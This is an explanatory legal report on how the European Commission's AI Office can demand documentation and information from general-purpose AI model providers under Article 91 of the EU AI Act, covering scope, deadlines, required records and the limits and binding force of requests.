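# Documentation and information requests to general-purpose AI model providers under the EU AI Act

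## The law, the regulator and the companies it can question

On 24 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office formally questioned companies about their general-purpose AI models for the first time. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* puts the number of companies at over 30.

Article 91 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (the AI Act) lets the European Commission ask a company for the documentation it must keep on how it built, trained and tested its model. The Commission can also ask for any additional information it needs to assess whether the company complies with the Act. Under the current text, on the Commission's *Article 91* page, the company "shall supply" the information, and it risks a fine if it doesn't.

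The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, dates from June 2024. Most of it concerns AI systems, which are finished products such as a chatbot or a program that screens job applications. The rules for a system depend largely on what people use it for. Chapter V covers the models that companies build those products on, and its rules apply however people later use the models.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems and changed very little for models. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not amend Articles 51 to 55 (which models the rules cover and what their providers must do), Articles 88 to 94 (supervision) or Article 101 (fines). A marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act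 by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also shows these articles unchanged, so a 2024 copy of the Act is still accurate on them.

### Which models, and which companies

Article 3 of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The model behind a popular chatbot is a typical example, while the chatbot itself is an AI system. The definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

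That definition contains no number, but the Act's recitals (the explanatory preamble, which guides interpretation) provide a rough one. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from before the Code of Practice was final, cites recital 98. Under that recital, a model should count if it has at least a billion parameters and its developer trained it on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. Parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. In self-supervision, the model learns from the structure of the data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word. A model that handles only text, or only images, can still qualify.

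Some of these models carry extra duties. The Act calls them general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, and defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) has a more concrete list:

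- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation
- threats to fundamental rights

A model enters this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as its number of users and its access to tools.

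Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once the computation used to train it totals more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion single steps of computer arithmetic). Training at that scale costs tens of millions of euros, according to the Commission's questions and answers, which rely on a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Computation is a crude measure of capability, but it is practical because a company has to reserve computing power in advance and so can know before training ends that it will exceed the threshold. The Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops.

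A provider can challenge the presumption when it notifies the Commission, which it must do within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. It can argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. If the Commission is not convinced, the model remains classified as having systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

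The provider is the company or other body that develops a model, or has someone develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model and wherever it has its head office. A company that builds its own model into its own product and offers that product in the EU is, as a rule, also a provider. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can become a provider too, but the basic duties then cover only the modification. The Commission called the question of when a modifier becomes a provider "difficult".

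A provider based outside the EU needs an authorised representative, a person or company inside the EU with a written mandate to act on its behalf. The provider must make this appointment before it places the model on the market. The representative then has to:

- verify that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations
- keep a copy of that documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market
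- give the AI Office the information it needs to check compliance, when the Office sends a request that states its reasons
- cooperate with the authorities in any action they take over the model

The mandate must allow the AI Office to deal with the representative in addition to the provider, or instead of it, and under Article 91 the representative can answer a request for information. If it has reason to think that the provider is breaking its obligations, the representative must end the mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. (That is an awkward job for a firm that the provider has hired.)

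A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes its weights, architecture and usage information public, does not have to keep the technical documentation or appoint a representative, unless the model presents systemic risk. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Article 91 contains no open-source exception, so the Commission can question such a provider about its remaining duties.

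### The Commission and its AI Office

"The Commission" and "the AI Office" in the Act refer to the same regulator. Article 3 defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treats references to the Office as references to the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules for model providers, and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. The law firm WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes the Commission as "acting through" the Office. Formally, the Commission requests information, orders measures and imposes fines, while the Office monitors providers, talks to them and evaluates their models.

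Enforcement against model providers is more centralised than enforcement of the rest of the Act. In *Enforcement of the AI Act* (2026), Tristan Marcelin of the European Parliament's research service calls the overall arrangement a hybrid because member states and the Commission share enforcement. The stated reason for centralising enforcement for models is to pool scarce expertise at EU level (European Commission, *Recital 162*). National market surveillance authorities, which police AI systems in their own countries, cannot open a case against a model provider themselves, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers where they need this for their own tasks.

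Others can also prompt the AI Office to act. A downstream provider, a company that builds an AI system on a model, has a right to complain about the model's provider. The complaint must set out the facts and the provisions at issue. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), published on 31 July 2026, gives details of a channel for these complaints. People who work with a provider can report violations through a whistleblower tool. The scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts, advises on how to classify and evaluate models and alerts the AI Office to systemic risks, according to the European Commission.

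The Office also needs enough staff to do all this. The 2026 amendments added a provision that it should receive adequate resources, but made this subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

### Three dates

The rules for model providers took effect in stages, and the July 2026 amendments left these dates alone:

- **2 August 2025.** The duties began to apply. From this date, a provider placing a new model on the EU market had to comply with Chapter V.
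- **2 August 2026.** The Commission's enforcement powers began to apply, including requests under Article 91 and fines under Article 101.
- **2 August 2027.** Models that were already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply by this date.

The Commission has been able to request documentation and information since August 2026, but providers of older models may still be putting their documentation together until August 2027. An incomplete file for an older model is therefore weaker evidence of an infringement than the same file would be for a model released in 2026.

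During the first year, providers had duties that nobody could enforce. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* says the Office could only engage with providers informally until August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them.

The Code of Practice is a voluntary code from 2025 that sets out how providers can meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance, but a provider can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. A provider that neither adheres to the Code nor follows a harmonised European standard has to show the Commission another adequate means of complying.

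### The powers, from monitoring to fines

| Article | Who acts | What they can do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89: monitoring | AI Office | Monitor compliance, including adherence to codes of practice | None stated |
| 90: expert alerts | Scientific panel | Send the AI Office a reasoned alert about a model | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model meets the systemic-risk test |
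| 91: requests for information | Commission | Demand documentation and additional information | Additional information must be necessary to assess compliance |
| 92: evaluations | AI Office, after consulting the AI Board of member states | Test the model, with access through an API (a software connection) or other means, including source code | Article 91 information is insufficient, or the aim is to investigate systemic risk |
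| 93: measures | Commission | Require compliance steps or risk mitigation; restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Necessary and appropriate; mitigation also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |
| 101: fines | Commission | Fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Intent or negligence, and a chance for the provider to be heard |

The Commission doesn't have to follow the order of this table. For instance, an alert from the panel can trigger the later powers, but the European Commission's *Article 90* does not make an alert a precondition for any of them.

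The order is binding only when the AI Office wants to evaluate a model to check a provider's compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can do so only where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Office therefore has to request information before it tests a model for compliance, and it needs to be able to explain why the answers were insufficient. This makes the request for information the usual first formal step in a compliance case.

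The AI Office does not always have to request information before it evaluates a model. Article 92's second ground for an evaluation is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, and this requires no prior request. In principle, the Office could go straight to testing the most advanced models, which worry people most.

The AI Office will often contact providers informally before using its formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the Office's preferred first step, with the formal powers reserved for cases where dialogue is not enough.

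*Article 93* of the AI Act lets the European Commission tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, the duties common to all providers, without first evaluating the model. The clause does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so on a plain reading the Commission cannot use it to make a provider redo a poor risk assessment. The Commission can order mitigation measures, but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict or withdraw the model, or fine the provider for breaching Article 55.

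The European Commission does not have to wait until the end of the process to impose a fine. Under *Article 101*, it can fine a provider for failing to comply with an Article 91 request or for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the provider's model otherwise complies with the Act.

Articles 88 to 94 give the Commission no power to search a model provider's offices. Since the 2026 amendments, however, the AI Office has had its own powers over certain AI systems, chiefly those whose provider also developed the underlying model and those built into very large online platforms. For these systems, its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Such an inspection might reveal something about the underlying model, but for information on the model itself the Commission depends on whatever access it obtains for an evaluation,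 on tips and complaints, and above all on the records that the provider keeps and hands over.

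## The documentation providers must already hold

Under Article 91(1), the Commission can request "the documentation drawn up by the provider in accordance with Articles 53 and 55" (European Commission text of July 2026). Unlike the additional information that the Commission can also request, this documentation should be on file before any request arrives. Articles 53 and 55 require four kinds:

- technical documentation for the authorities, which the provider hands over on request (Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI)
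- information for companies that build AI systems on the model, which the provider makes available to them directly (Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII)
- a public summary of the content used for training (Article 53(1)(d))
- for models with systemic risk, records of testing, risk assessment, serious incidents and security (Article 55)

The Commission can request any of these documents, so it can compare what a provider told its customers with what the provider wrote for the regulator. Providers also need a copyright policy. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires them to "put in place" this policy but to "draw up" the other documents, so it is less clear that the policy counts as documentation. However, a provider would struggle to prove that it had an unwritten policy.

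### What Annex XI requires of every provider

The minimum contents of the technical documentation are in *Annex XI*, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces. Its first section applies to all general-purpose AI models except exempt open-source ones. The contents have to be "appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so a small, low-risk model can have a shorter file. The section begins with a general description of the model:

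| Item | What it tells a regulator |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks, and the kinds of AI system the model can go into | Where the model is likely to turn up, including in high-risk systems |
| Acceptable use policies | What the provider forbids, which the AI Office can compare with complaints |
| Release date and methods of distribution | When the duties began to apply, and how easily the provider could withdraw the model |
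| Architecture and number of parameters | How large the model is and what type it belongs to |
| Type and format of inputs and outputs | Whether the model handles text, images or something else, which bears on whether it is general-purpose |
| Licence | Whether the open-source exemption might apply |

The documentation must also include five more detailed items. One covers the instructions, infrastructure and tools that a company needs to build the model into a product. If that product fails, a regulator can use this information to help work out whether the provider gave adequate instructions.

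Another part of the documentation covers the design of the model and its training: the methods, the main choices and the reasons for them, and what the provider designed the model to optimise for. If the AI Office is looking into a model that flatters its users, this part should show whether the provider trained it on users' ratings.

The item on data is the longest. The provider must describe the type, origin and amount of data used for training, testing and validation, and how it obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data. Where applicable, it must also describe how it detects unsuitable sources and identifiable biases. The AI Office would look here first for evidence on copyright, personal data or illegal material. But the file only describes the data, so the Office could use it to establish that a provider had a filter, but not that the filter worked.

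Providers must also document the computing resources and time used for training. The total number of operations helps determine which rules apply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines treats a model as general-purpose, with some exceptions, if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

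A regulator can also check the figures against each other. An Nvidia A100 chip performs at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second in the number format common in training, or about 2.7 × 10^19 a day. A provider that reports 400,000 A100 days can have used at most about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, and in practice much less, because chips never run at their peak for months. If the same provider reported 3 × 10^25 operations, at least one of the two figures would be wrong.

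The last item is the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing resources used. This item has little to do with safety, though a measured figure provides another way to check the reported amount of computation.

### What Annex XI adds for models with systemic risk

The second section of Annex XI applies only to models with systemic risk, and has three items.

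The provider must describe in detail its evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying the model's limitations. A regulator needs all of these to interpret a score. If a model fails 90% of the tasks in a test of hacking skills, it might be harmless, or the provider might have picked very hard tasks or given the model poor tools.

Where applicable, the file also describes adversarial testing, in which people inside or outside the company try to make the model misbehave, and adaptations such as fine-tuning and alignment training. The AI Office can then see who tested the model this way and what the provider changed to make it safer. The third item, also where applicable, is the system architecture, meaning how the software components fit together. This matters because some safeguards, such as filters on a chatbot's answers, sit outside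 the model and are lost when someone uses the model on its own.

Annex XI does not require a risk assessment. A provider could complete both sections without estimating how likely any harm is or explaining why it considered the model safe enough to release.

The duty to assess risk is in *Article 55*, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, which is uneven about paperwork. Providers of models with systemic risk must do four things under it:

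- evaluate the model, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing"
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level
- track, document and report serious incidents
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

Only the first and third of the four duties in Article 55 mention documentation, so the article doesn't explicitly require a provider to write down its risk assessment. In practice the provider has to, because it must be able to demonstrate compliance, and that would be hard without a written assessment. The Code of Practice is much more specific about what to write.

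### The Model Documentation Form and its three audiences

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a Model Documentation Form for the duties that apply to all providers. The form combines the first section of Annex XI with Annex XII, which lists the information for companies building on the model. Signatories can use another format, but they must document all the information listed in the form by the time they place the model on the EU market.

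Crosses beside each item show whether it is intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Model providers give downstream providers their items without waiting for a request. The AI Office receives its items only when it asks, and national authorities must request theirs through the AI Office. A national authority might do so when checking a high-risk system that one company has built on another company's model.

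The three audiences often get the same fact at different levels of precision:

| Fact | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | At least two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range |
| Computation used for training | At least two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not included |
| Training time | Days elapsed and days of chip use | A range, such as 1 to 3 months | Not included |
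| Amount of data | At least two significant figures | At least one significant figure | Not included |

A completed form is fairly short. The recommended lengths of its written answers total roughly 3,000 words, including 400 on the training process and 20 on the architecture. An investigator would get a decent overview from it, but would probably have to request more information to answer a detailed question.

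The form also has no field for the results of the model's evaluation, which Article 53(1)(a) requires every non-exempt provider to include in its documentation. Providers of models with systemic risk record these results under the Code's safety chapter. Other providers would be wise to add them to their documentation, especially since the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

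Signatories commit to updating the documentation when the facts change and to keeping earlier versions until ten years after the model reached the market. The AI Office can then find out what a provider had on file at the time of an incident, as well as what it has now. Signatories also commit to checking the documentation's quality and protecting it from unintended alterations.

### What customers and the public receive

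The information for downstream providers should give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own obligations. Annex XII, which lists this information, repeats much of the general description in Annex XI and adds practical details, such as relevant software versions and the maximum size of inputs and outputs. It omits computation, energy use and the reasons for design choices.

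Under the Code, a downstream provider can also ask for further information it needs, and the signatory must answer within 14 days except in exceptional circumstances. This limit does not apply to requests from the AI Office, which sets the deadline in each request.

Providers must publish a summary of their training data using the AI Office's template, which appears in the Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The Model Documentation Form uses the same template's definitions of data sources, so an official can compare the confidential form with the public summary category by category. A provider that ticked "user data" on the form but left it out of the summary would have to explain the discrepancy.

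Signatories also publish information about the web crawlers that collect their training data, including whether the crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website can tell crawlers to stay away. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the AI Office discussed this commitment with signatories at a meeting in July 2026.

### The Safety and Security Framework

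A signatory whose model has systemic risk also writes two documents that it sends to the AI Office unprompted. One is the Safety and Security Framework, which sets out how the company manages systemic risk across its models. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), it has to include:

- the points in a model's life at which the company will run additional, lighter tests
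- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, normally a series of measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities
- the safety and security measures needed at each tier
- estimates of when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier it has reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in the decision to go ahead, and how
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks
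- how the company will update the Framework

A company might, for example, define a tier for biological risk as the ability to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. It would state in advance what protection it would need before releasing a model with that ability. At least one tier must be beyond the current model's abilities. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written as if by a hypothetical AI developer, shows what a complete Framework might look like.

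The part on responsibility must name more than a single safety team. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides responsibility into four roles: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The AI Office can use this part to decide whom to question.

A "marginal-risk" clause can weaken the rest of a Framework. It covers cases where a company considers pushing its model's capabilities further because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe system. CADE reported that, at the July 2026 meeting, the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Anyone reading a Framework's tiers should also check for such a clause.

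The provider must confirm its Framework by completing its internal approvals within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model meets the systemic-risk condition, and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. The AI Office then gets unredacted access to the Framework within five business days.

The company reviews the Framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if there is reason to doubt it, to check whether it is adequate and whether staff have followed it. The review has to cover any cases where staff didn't follow the Framework, and why. Under the Code, the company automatically sends the AI Office the Framework and its updates, but the safety chapter doesn't mention sending the review, so the review is an obvious thing to ask for in an Article 91 request.

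### The Model Report

The second document, the Safety and Security Model Report, sets out the risk assessment and mitigations for a particular model. It describes how the company built the model, how people use it and how the company intends it to behave, including its system prompt (the instructions the model receives before a conversation). One report can cover several models if their assessments make sense only together.

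The company must also justify in detail why the systemic risks are acceptable, which Annex XI does not require. It has to explain its safety margins and how it decided to proceed, and state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are particularly useful to a regulator because the company commits itself in advance to what would undermine its case.

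The report must also contain the supporting evidence. This includes estimates of each systemic risk, a comparison of the risks with and without safeguards, and all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks. The provider must explain how it ran and scored each evaluation, and what access and resources the testers had. It must also describe its safeguards and their limitations, and attach or link to any available reports from outside evaluators. If it used no outside evaluators, it must justify that.

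For each relevant evaluation, the company also supplies at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples are too few to verify a score on a test with hundreds of tasks, but they can reveal that a test was badly set up, for instance if the model kept failing because a tool was broken. The AI Office can ask for more samples later.

The provider should give the AI Office the report by the time the model reaches the market. If the AI Office considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may submit the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the risk landscape. The provider may redact the full report only where national security law requires it.

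An update is due within a reasonable time once the company has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification. That could be a serious incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or a better test showing that earlier results were too low. If the company changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

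A company must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months. The company can skip an update if the model's capabilities and behaviour haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to or safer than one it has already assessed. Each update must include a version number, a date and a list of what changed and why.

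### What is left to request, and how long records last

The AI Office should already have a signatory's Framework and Model Reports by the time it sends a request. The safety chapter also requires the signatory to keep more detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations, ready to give to the AI Office on request.

Signatories also keep track of their key decisions on risk and their reasons for choosing particular methods. They can leave this material in emails, meeting notes and internal systems, and compile it only when the AI Office asks. A provider that truthfully answers that it has no such document may still have to produce one from these records.

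| Record under the Code | When it goes to the AI Office | How long the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | On request | Earlier versions until 10 years after the model reached the market |
| Framework and updates | Within 5 business days of confirmation | No period given |
| Model Report | By the time the model reaches the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | No period given |
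| Model Report updates | Within 5 business days of confirmation | No period given |
| Detailed descriptions of architecture, integration, evaluations and safety mitigations | On request | At least 10 years after the model reached the market |
| Serious incident records | First report 2 to 15 days after the company learns of its model's involvement | At least 5 years from the document or the incident, whichever is later |

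The first incident report is due within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for other serious harm.

### Providers that have not signed the Code

Meta, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed the Code by January 2026, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

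These companies don't have to produce a Model Documentation Form or a document called a Model Report. But Annexes XI and XII apply to them as they do to other providers, and wherever they don't follow the Code, they have to show compliance by other adequate means. The European Commission says in its FAQ that it expects them to argue why those means are adequate, and it then assesses their arguments.

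Annex XI is fairly simple to follow, because the provider can work through its list in any format. Article 55 is harder, because without the Code's list of contents the provider has to decide what counts as an adequate risk assessment and defend that choice. It would probably need to cover much the same ground as a Model Report, including which risks it considered, how it tested for them, what it did about them and why it judged the remaining risk acceptable. It could leave out parts of the Code's method if it can show that another method works as well.

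Providers that haven't signed the Code aren't bound by its duty to send the AI Office a Framework and Model Report automatically, so it may know much less about them before it requests information. An Article 91 request is then the AI Office's main way to see their risk assessments. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports that the AI Office expected providers to have already drafted the documentation and either signed the Code or complied with its three chapters another way.

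### Open-source models

The open-source exemption covers the information for downstream providers as well as the technical documentation. A model qualifies only if its licence allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it.

The Commission reads the open-source exemption narrowly. A provider that makes money from the model loses the exemption, and PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that this includes charging only commercial users. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts as making money, unless the provider does it strictly for security and gains nothing commercially. Many models described as "open" would not qualify because their licences restrict commercial use.

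The Commission can ask an open-source provider for its copyright policy, its training-data summary, and evidence that the exemption applies. Published weights don't reveal how much computation went into training or where the data came from, so the exemption leaves the AI Office with less information than it would otherwise get.

A provider would also lose the exemption if the Commission later designated its open model as having systemic risk. It would then need a full Annex XI file, including training details it may never have recorded.

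### A company that fine-tunes someone else's model

A software company that trains another firm's model further on legal documents and sells the result may have to hold Annex XI documentation, depending on whether it has become the provider of a new model. Under the European Commission's FAQ, it becomes one if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes this threshold as an "indicative criterion". The threshold doesn't apply when the original provider updates its own model, in which case the provider updates its existing documentation.

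For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the one-third threshold for modifications is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, more than 30 times the amount at which a model built from scratch normally counts as general-purpose. The Commission expects few current modifications to reach it, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

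The company in the example would almost certainly fall below the threshold of one third of the original computation. If so, it is not a model provider, and the Commission cannot use Article 91 to demand Annex XI documentation from it. The original provider has its own file, but that file need not describe the fine-tuning. This matters most when the modification is small but dangerous. The European Commission's earlier questions and answers acknowledge that people can more easily remove the safeguards from open models. Removing them can take far less than a third of the original computation.

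If the company did cross the threshold, it would have to document its changes and the new training data, and name the original model. The Commission would have to ask the original provider for everything else. But if that provider has an open-source exemption, there may be no Annex XI file on the original model. No one would then hold a complete record, even without anyone having broken the law.

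The test is also hard to apply, because the company needs to know how much computation the original model took to tell whether it has used a third of that amount. In the Model Documentation Form, that figure goes to the AI Office and national authorities but not to downstream providers. Unless the original provider has published it or agrees to share it, the company has to guess.

### A document that the provider never wrote

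Suppose the AI Office requests the technical documentation for a model released in March 2026, and the provider truthfully answers that none exists. That answer is neither incorrect nor misleading. Read literally, Article 91(1) covers documentation "drawn up by the provider", and this provider has drawn up none.

Article 53(1)(a) requires a provider to draw up documentation and keep it up to date so that it can hand it over on request. This duty applies from the model's release, even if the AI Office hasn't yet asked for anything. A provider that tells the AI Office it has no documentation is therefore giving it evidence of a breach of Article 53, and the Commission doesn't need to find anything wrong with the model. Otherwise, a provider could avoid scrutiny by keeping no documentation.

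To find a breach, the Commission would still have to establish that the model is general-purpose, that the company is its provider, and that no open-source exemption applies. The duty must also have started, so a missing file for a model released before August 2025 is not a breach until August 2027. Finally, the law itself must require the document. A non-signatory's lack of a Model Report does not by itself prove a breach, because only the Code requires one, but Annex XI does require a description of how the provider evaluated a model with systemic risk.

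Signatories also had a year of leniency, which ended on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the AI Office would treat those that had not implemented every commitment immediately as acting in good faith.

If a provider has no record of adversarial testing, it may have skipped the testing or failed to document it. Either is a breach of Article 55(1)(a), which requires the provider to conduct and document the tests. The difference still matters for safety, and the Commission would need other evidence, such as computing logs or interviews with the testers, to establish which happened.

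A provider that writes the documentation only after a request arrives can still give the AI Office the information it wanted, but the provider was in breach until then. The Model Documentation Form includes a version number and the date of the last update, and signatories must keep earlier versions. If a provider sends version 1, dated a week after the request, for a model it released six months earlier, the AI Office can ask where the earlier versions are.

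## What a request may ask for, and its limits

The Commission can request more than the documentation that providers must already hold. Article 91(1) of the Act also covers "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". No court has yet ruled on how far those words extend. The best guide is EU competition law, under which the Commission has questioned companies for decades and the courts have ruled on when it goes too far. Those rulings apply to Article 91 only by analogy, and the analogy is closer on some points than on others.

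### The wording of Article 91(1)

"Information" is broader than "documents", so the Commission can ask a question that no existing document answers, such as how many employees can copy the model's weights, and the provider has to work out the answer. The Commission can also ask for raw material such as test logs, or for an explanation of a figure in the Annex XI file. The word "any" suggests that the information does not have to be listed in the Act or the Code.

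The word "necessary" applies only to this additional information. The Commission doesn't have to show that it needs the documentation under Articles 53 and 55, presumably because the provider wrote much of it for the regulator. A provider could still invoke proportionality, a general principle of EU law, to avoid handing over its Annex XI file, but it would have a weak case.

The Commission may make a request only to assess compliance. The request can be part of a routine check, since Article 91 doesn't require the Commission to suspect a breach. The Commission may not use a request to collect material for a policy paper or a future law. This limit would be hard to enforce, because almost any fact about how a company builds its models is relevant to one of its duties.

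Article 91 covers compliance "with this Regulation", so the Commission can't use it to investigate breaches of other laws. The limit is less clear for copyright, because Article 53 requires providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and the Commission can ask how that policy works in practice. Under recital 108, however, the AI Office should not check the training data work by work. The Commission could probably justify asking for the code that excludes websites whose owners have opted out of training, but it would be harder to justify asking for the title of every book in the dataset.

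Under Article 91, the Commission can send a request only to the model's provider or its representative, not to the company that rented out the chips or supplied the data. Competition law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, let the Commission question other businesses too if they may have the information, and the DSA expressly includes the platforms' auditors.

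A request that the scientific panel has prompted can have a different purpose. The information must then be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks, which include helping to develop methods for evaluating models. The Commission could use this route to find out how a provider's tests work, even if it had no question about that provider's compliance. (Article 91(3) refers to Article 68(2) for the panel's tasks, but that paragraph is about who can sit on the panel. The tasks are in the next one.)

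### What a request must state, and who answers it

Under Article 91(4), the Commission has to include five things in a request:

- its legal basis
- its purpose
- the information it wants
- the period for supplying that information
- the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information

In a dispute, the stated purpose will probably matter most, because a court can't judge whether information is necessary without knowing what it is for. For example, if a request says its purpose is to check compliance with the cybersecurity duty in Article 55, the provider can object to a question about copyright. If the stated purpose is "to assess compliance with the AI Act", the provider can hardly judge which questions are necessary, and could argue that the request is too vague to be valid.

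The provider or its representative must supply the information. A company does this through the people whom the law or its statutes authorise to represent it, typically its directors. Article 91 doesn't let the Commission summon an engineer for an interview, even if the engineer knows the answer.

Lawyers can also answer on a client's behalf, but the client remains "fully responsible" if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading. If a provider's safety team sends its law firm six test reports and the firm forwards five, the provider is responsible for the omission. The rule makes sense because the provider knows the facts and can check the answer before it is sent. Without the rule, a provider could blame its lawyers for anything it had left out itself.

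Article 91 has no matching sentence about the authorised representative. This makes little difference to who pays, because Article 101, in the European Commission's text, provides for fines only on providers. A fine also requires the provider to have acted intentionally or negligently, so a provider that gave its representative a full and accurate file, and had no reason to expect a mistake, might have a defence.

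### Simple request or binding decision?

In competition cases, Article 18 of Regulation 1/2003 lets the Commission request information by letter (a "simple request") or by formal decision. A company can decline to answer the letter without risking a fine, but it must answer a decision, as the National Law Review explains. Clifford Chance's *EC competition law requests for information after the CJEU's Cement judgments* (2016) describes the letter as more common. Article 67 of the DSA offers the same choice.

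Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its first requests "Simple request for information". That title would make sense under either of the other two laws, but the AI Act has no category of "simple" requests. Article 91 mentions only "the request for information".

The rest of the text doesn't settle the matter, because an Article 91 request has features of both kinds:

| | Simple request in competition law | Decision in competition law | Article 91 request |
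|---|---|---|---|
| Must warn of fines for a false answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must warn of penalties for not answering | No | Yes | No |
| Must mention the right to go to court | No | Yes | No |
| The law provides a fine for not answering | No | Yes | Yes |

A request under Article 91 resembles a simple request in its contents but carries the kind of penalty that comes with a decision. Article 101(1)(b) allows a fine if the provider "failed to comply with a request for a document or for information" under Article 91. This provision can be read in two ways.

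On one reading, every Article 91 request binds the provider, whatever its title. Article 101(1)(b) applies to any request under Article 91, and Article 91(5) states that the provider "shall" answer. Article 53(3) separately obliges providers to cooperate with the Commission. The DSA, adopted two years earlier, also provides for two kinds of request, so the EU's lawmakers could have included both in the AI Act if they had wanted them.

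The other is a two-step reading, under which a provider can fail to comply only with a request that the Commission has made binding through a formal decision. The best argument for it is that a request under Article 91 has to mention the fines for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but not any fine for failing to answer. A request for access to a model under Article 92, by contrast, has to mention the fines for refusing access. It would be odd to fine a company for not answering when the request gave no warning of that.

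Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published two days after the first requests went out, reports that companies are legally obliged to supply the information. It adds that if a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a new request, and the company risks a fine only after that. This could mean that the first request isn't binding, or that the provider has to answer from the start and the Commission has chosen to send a reminder before it fines anyone.

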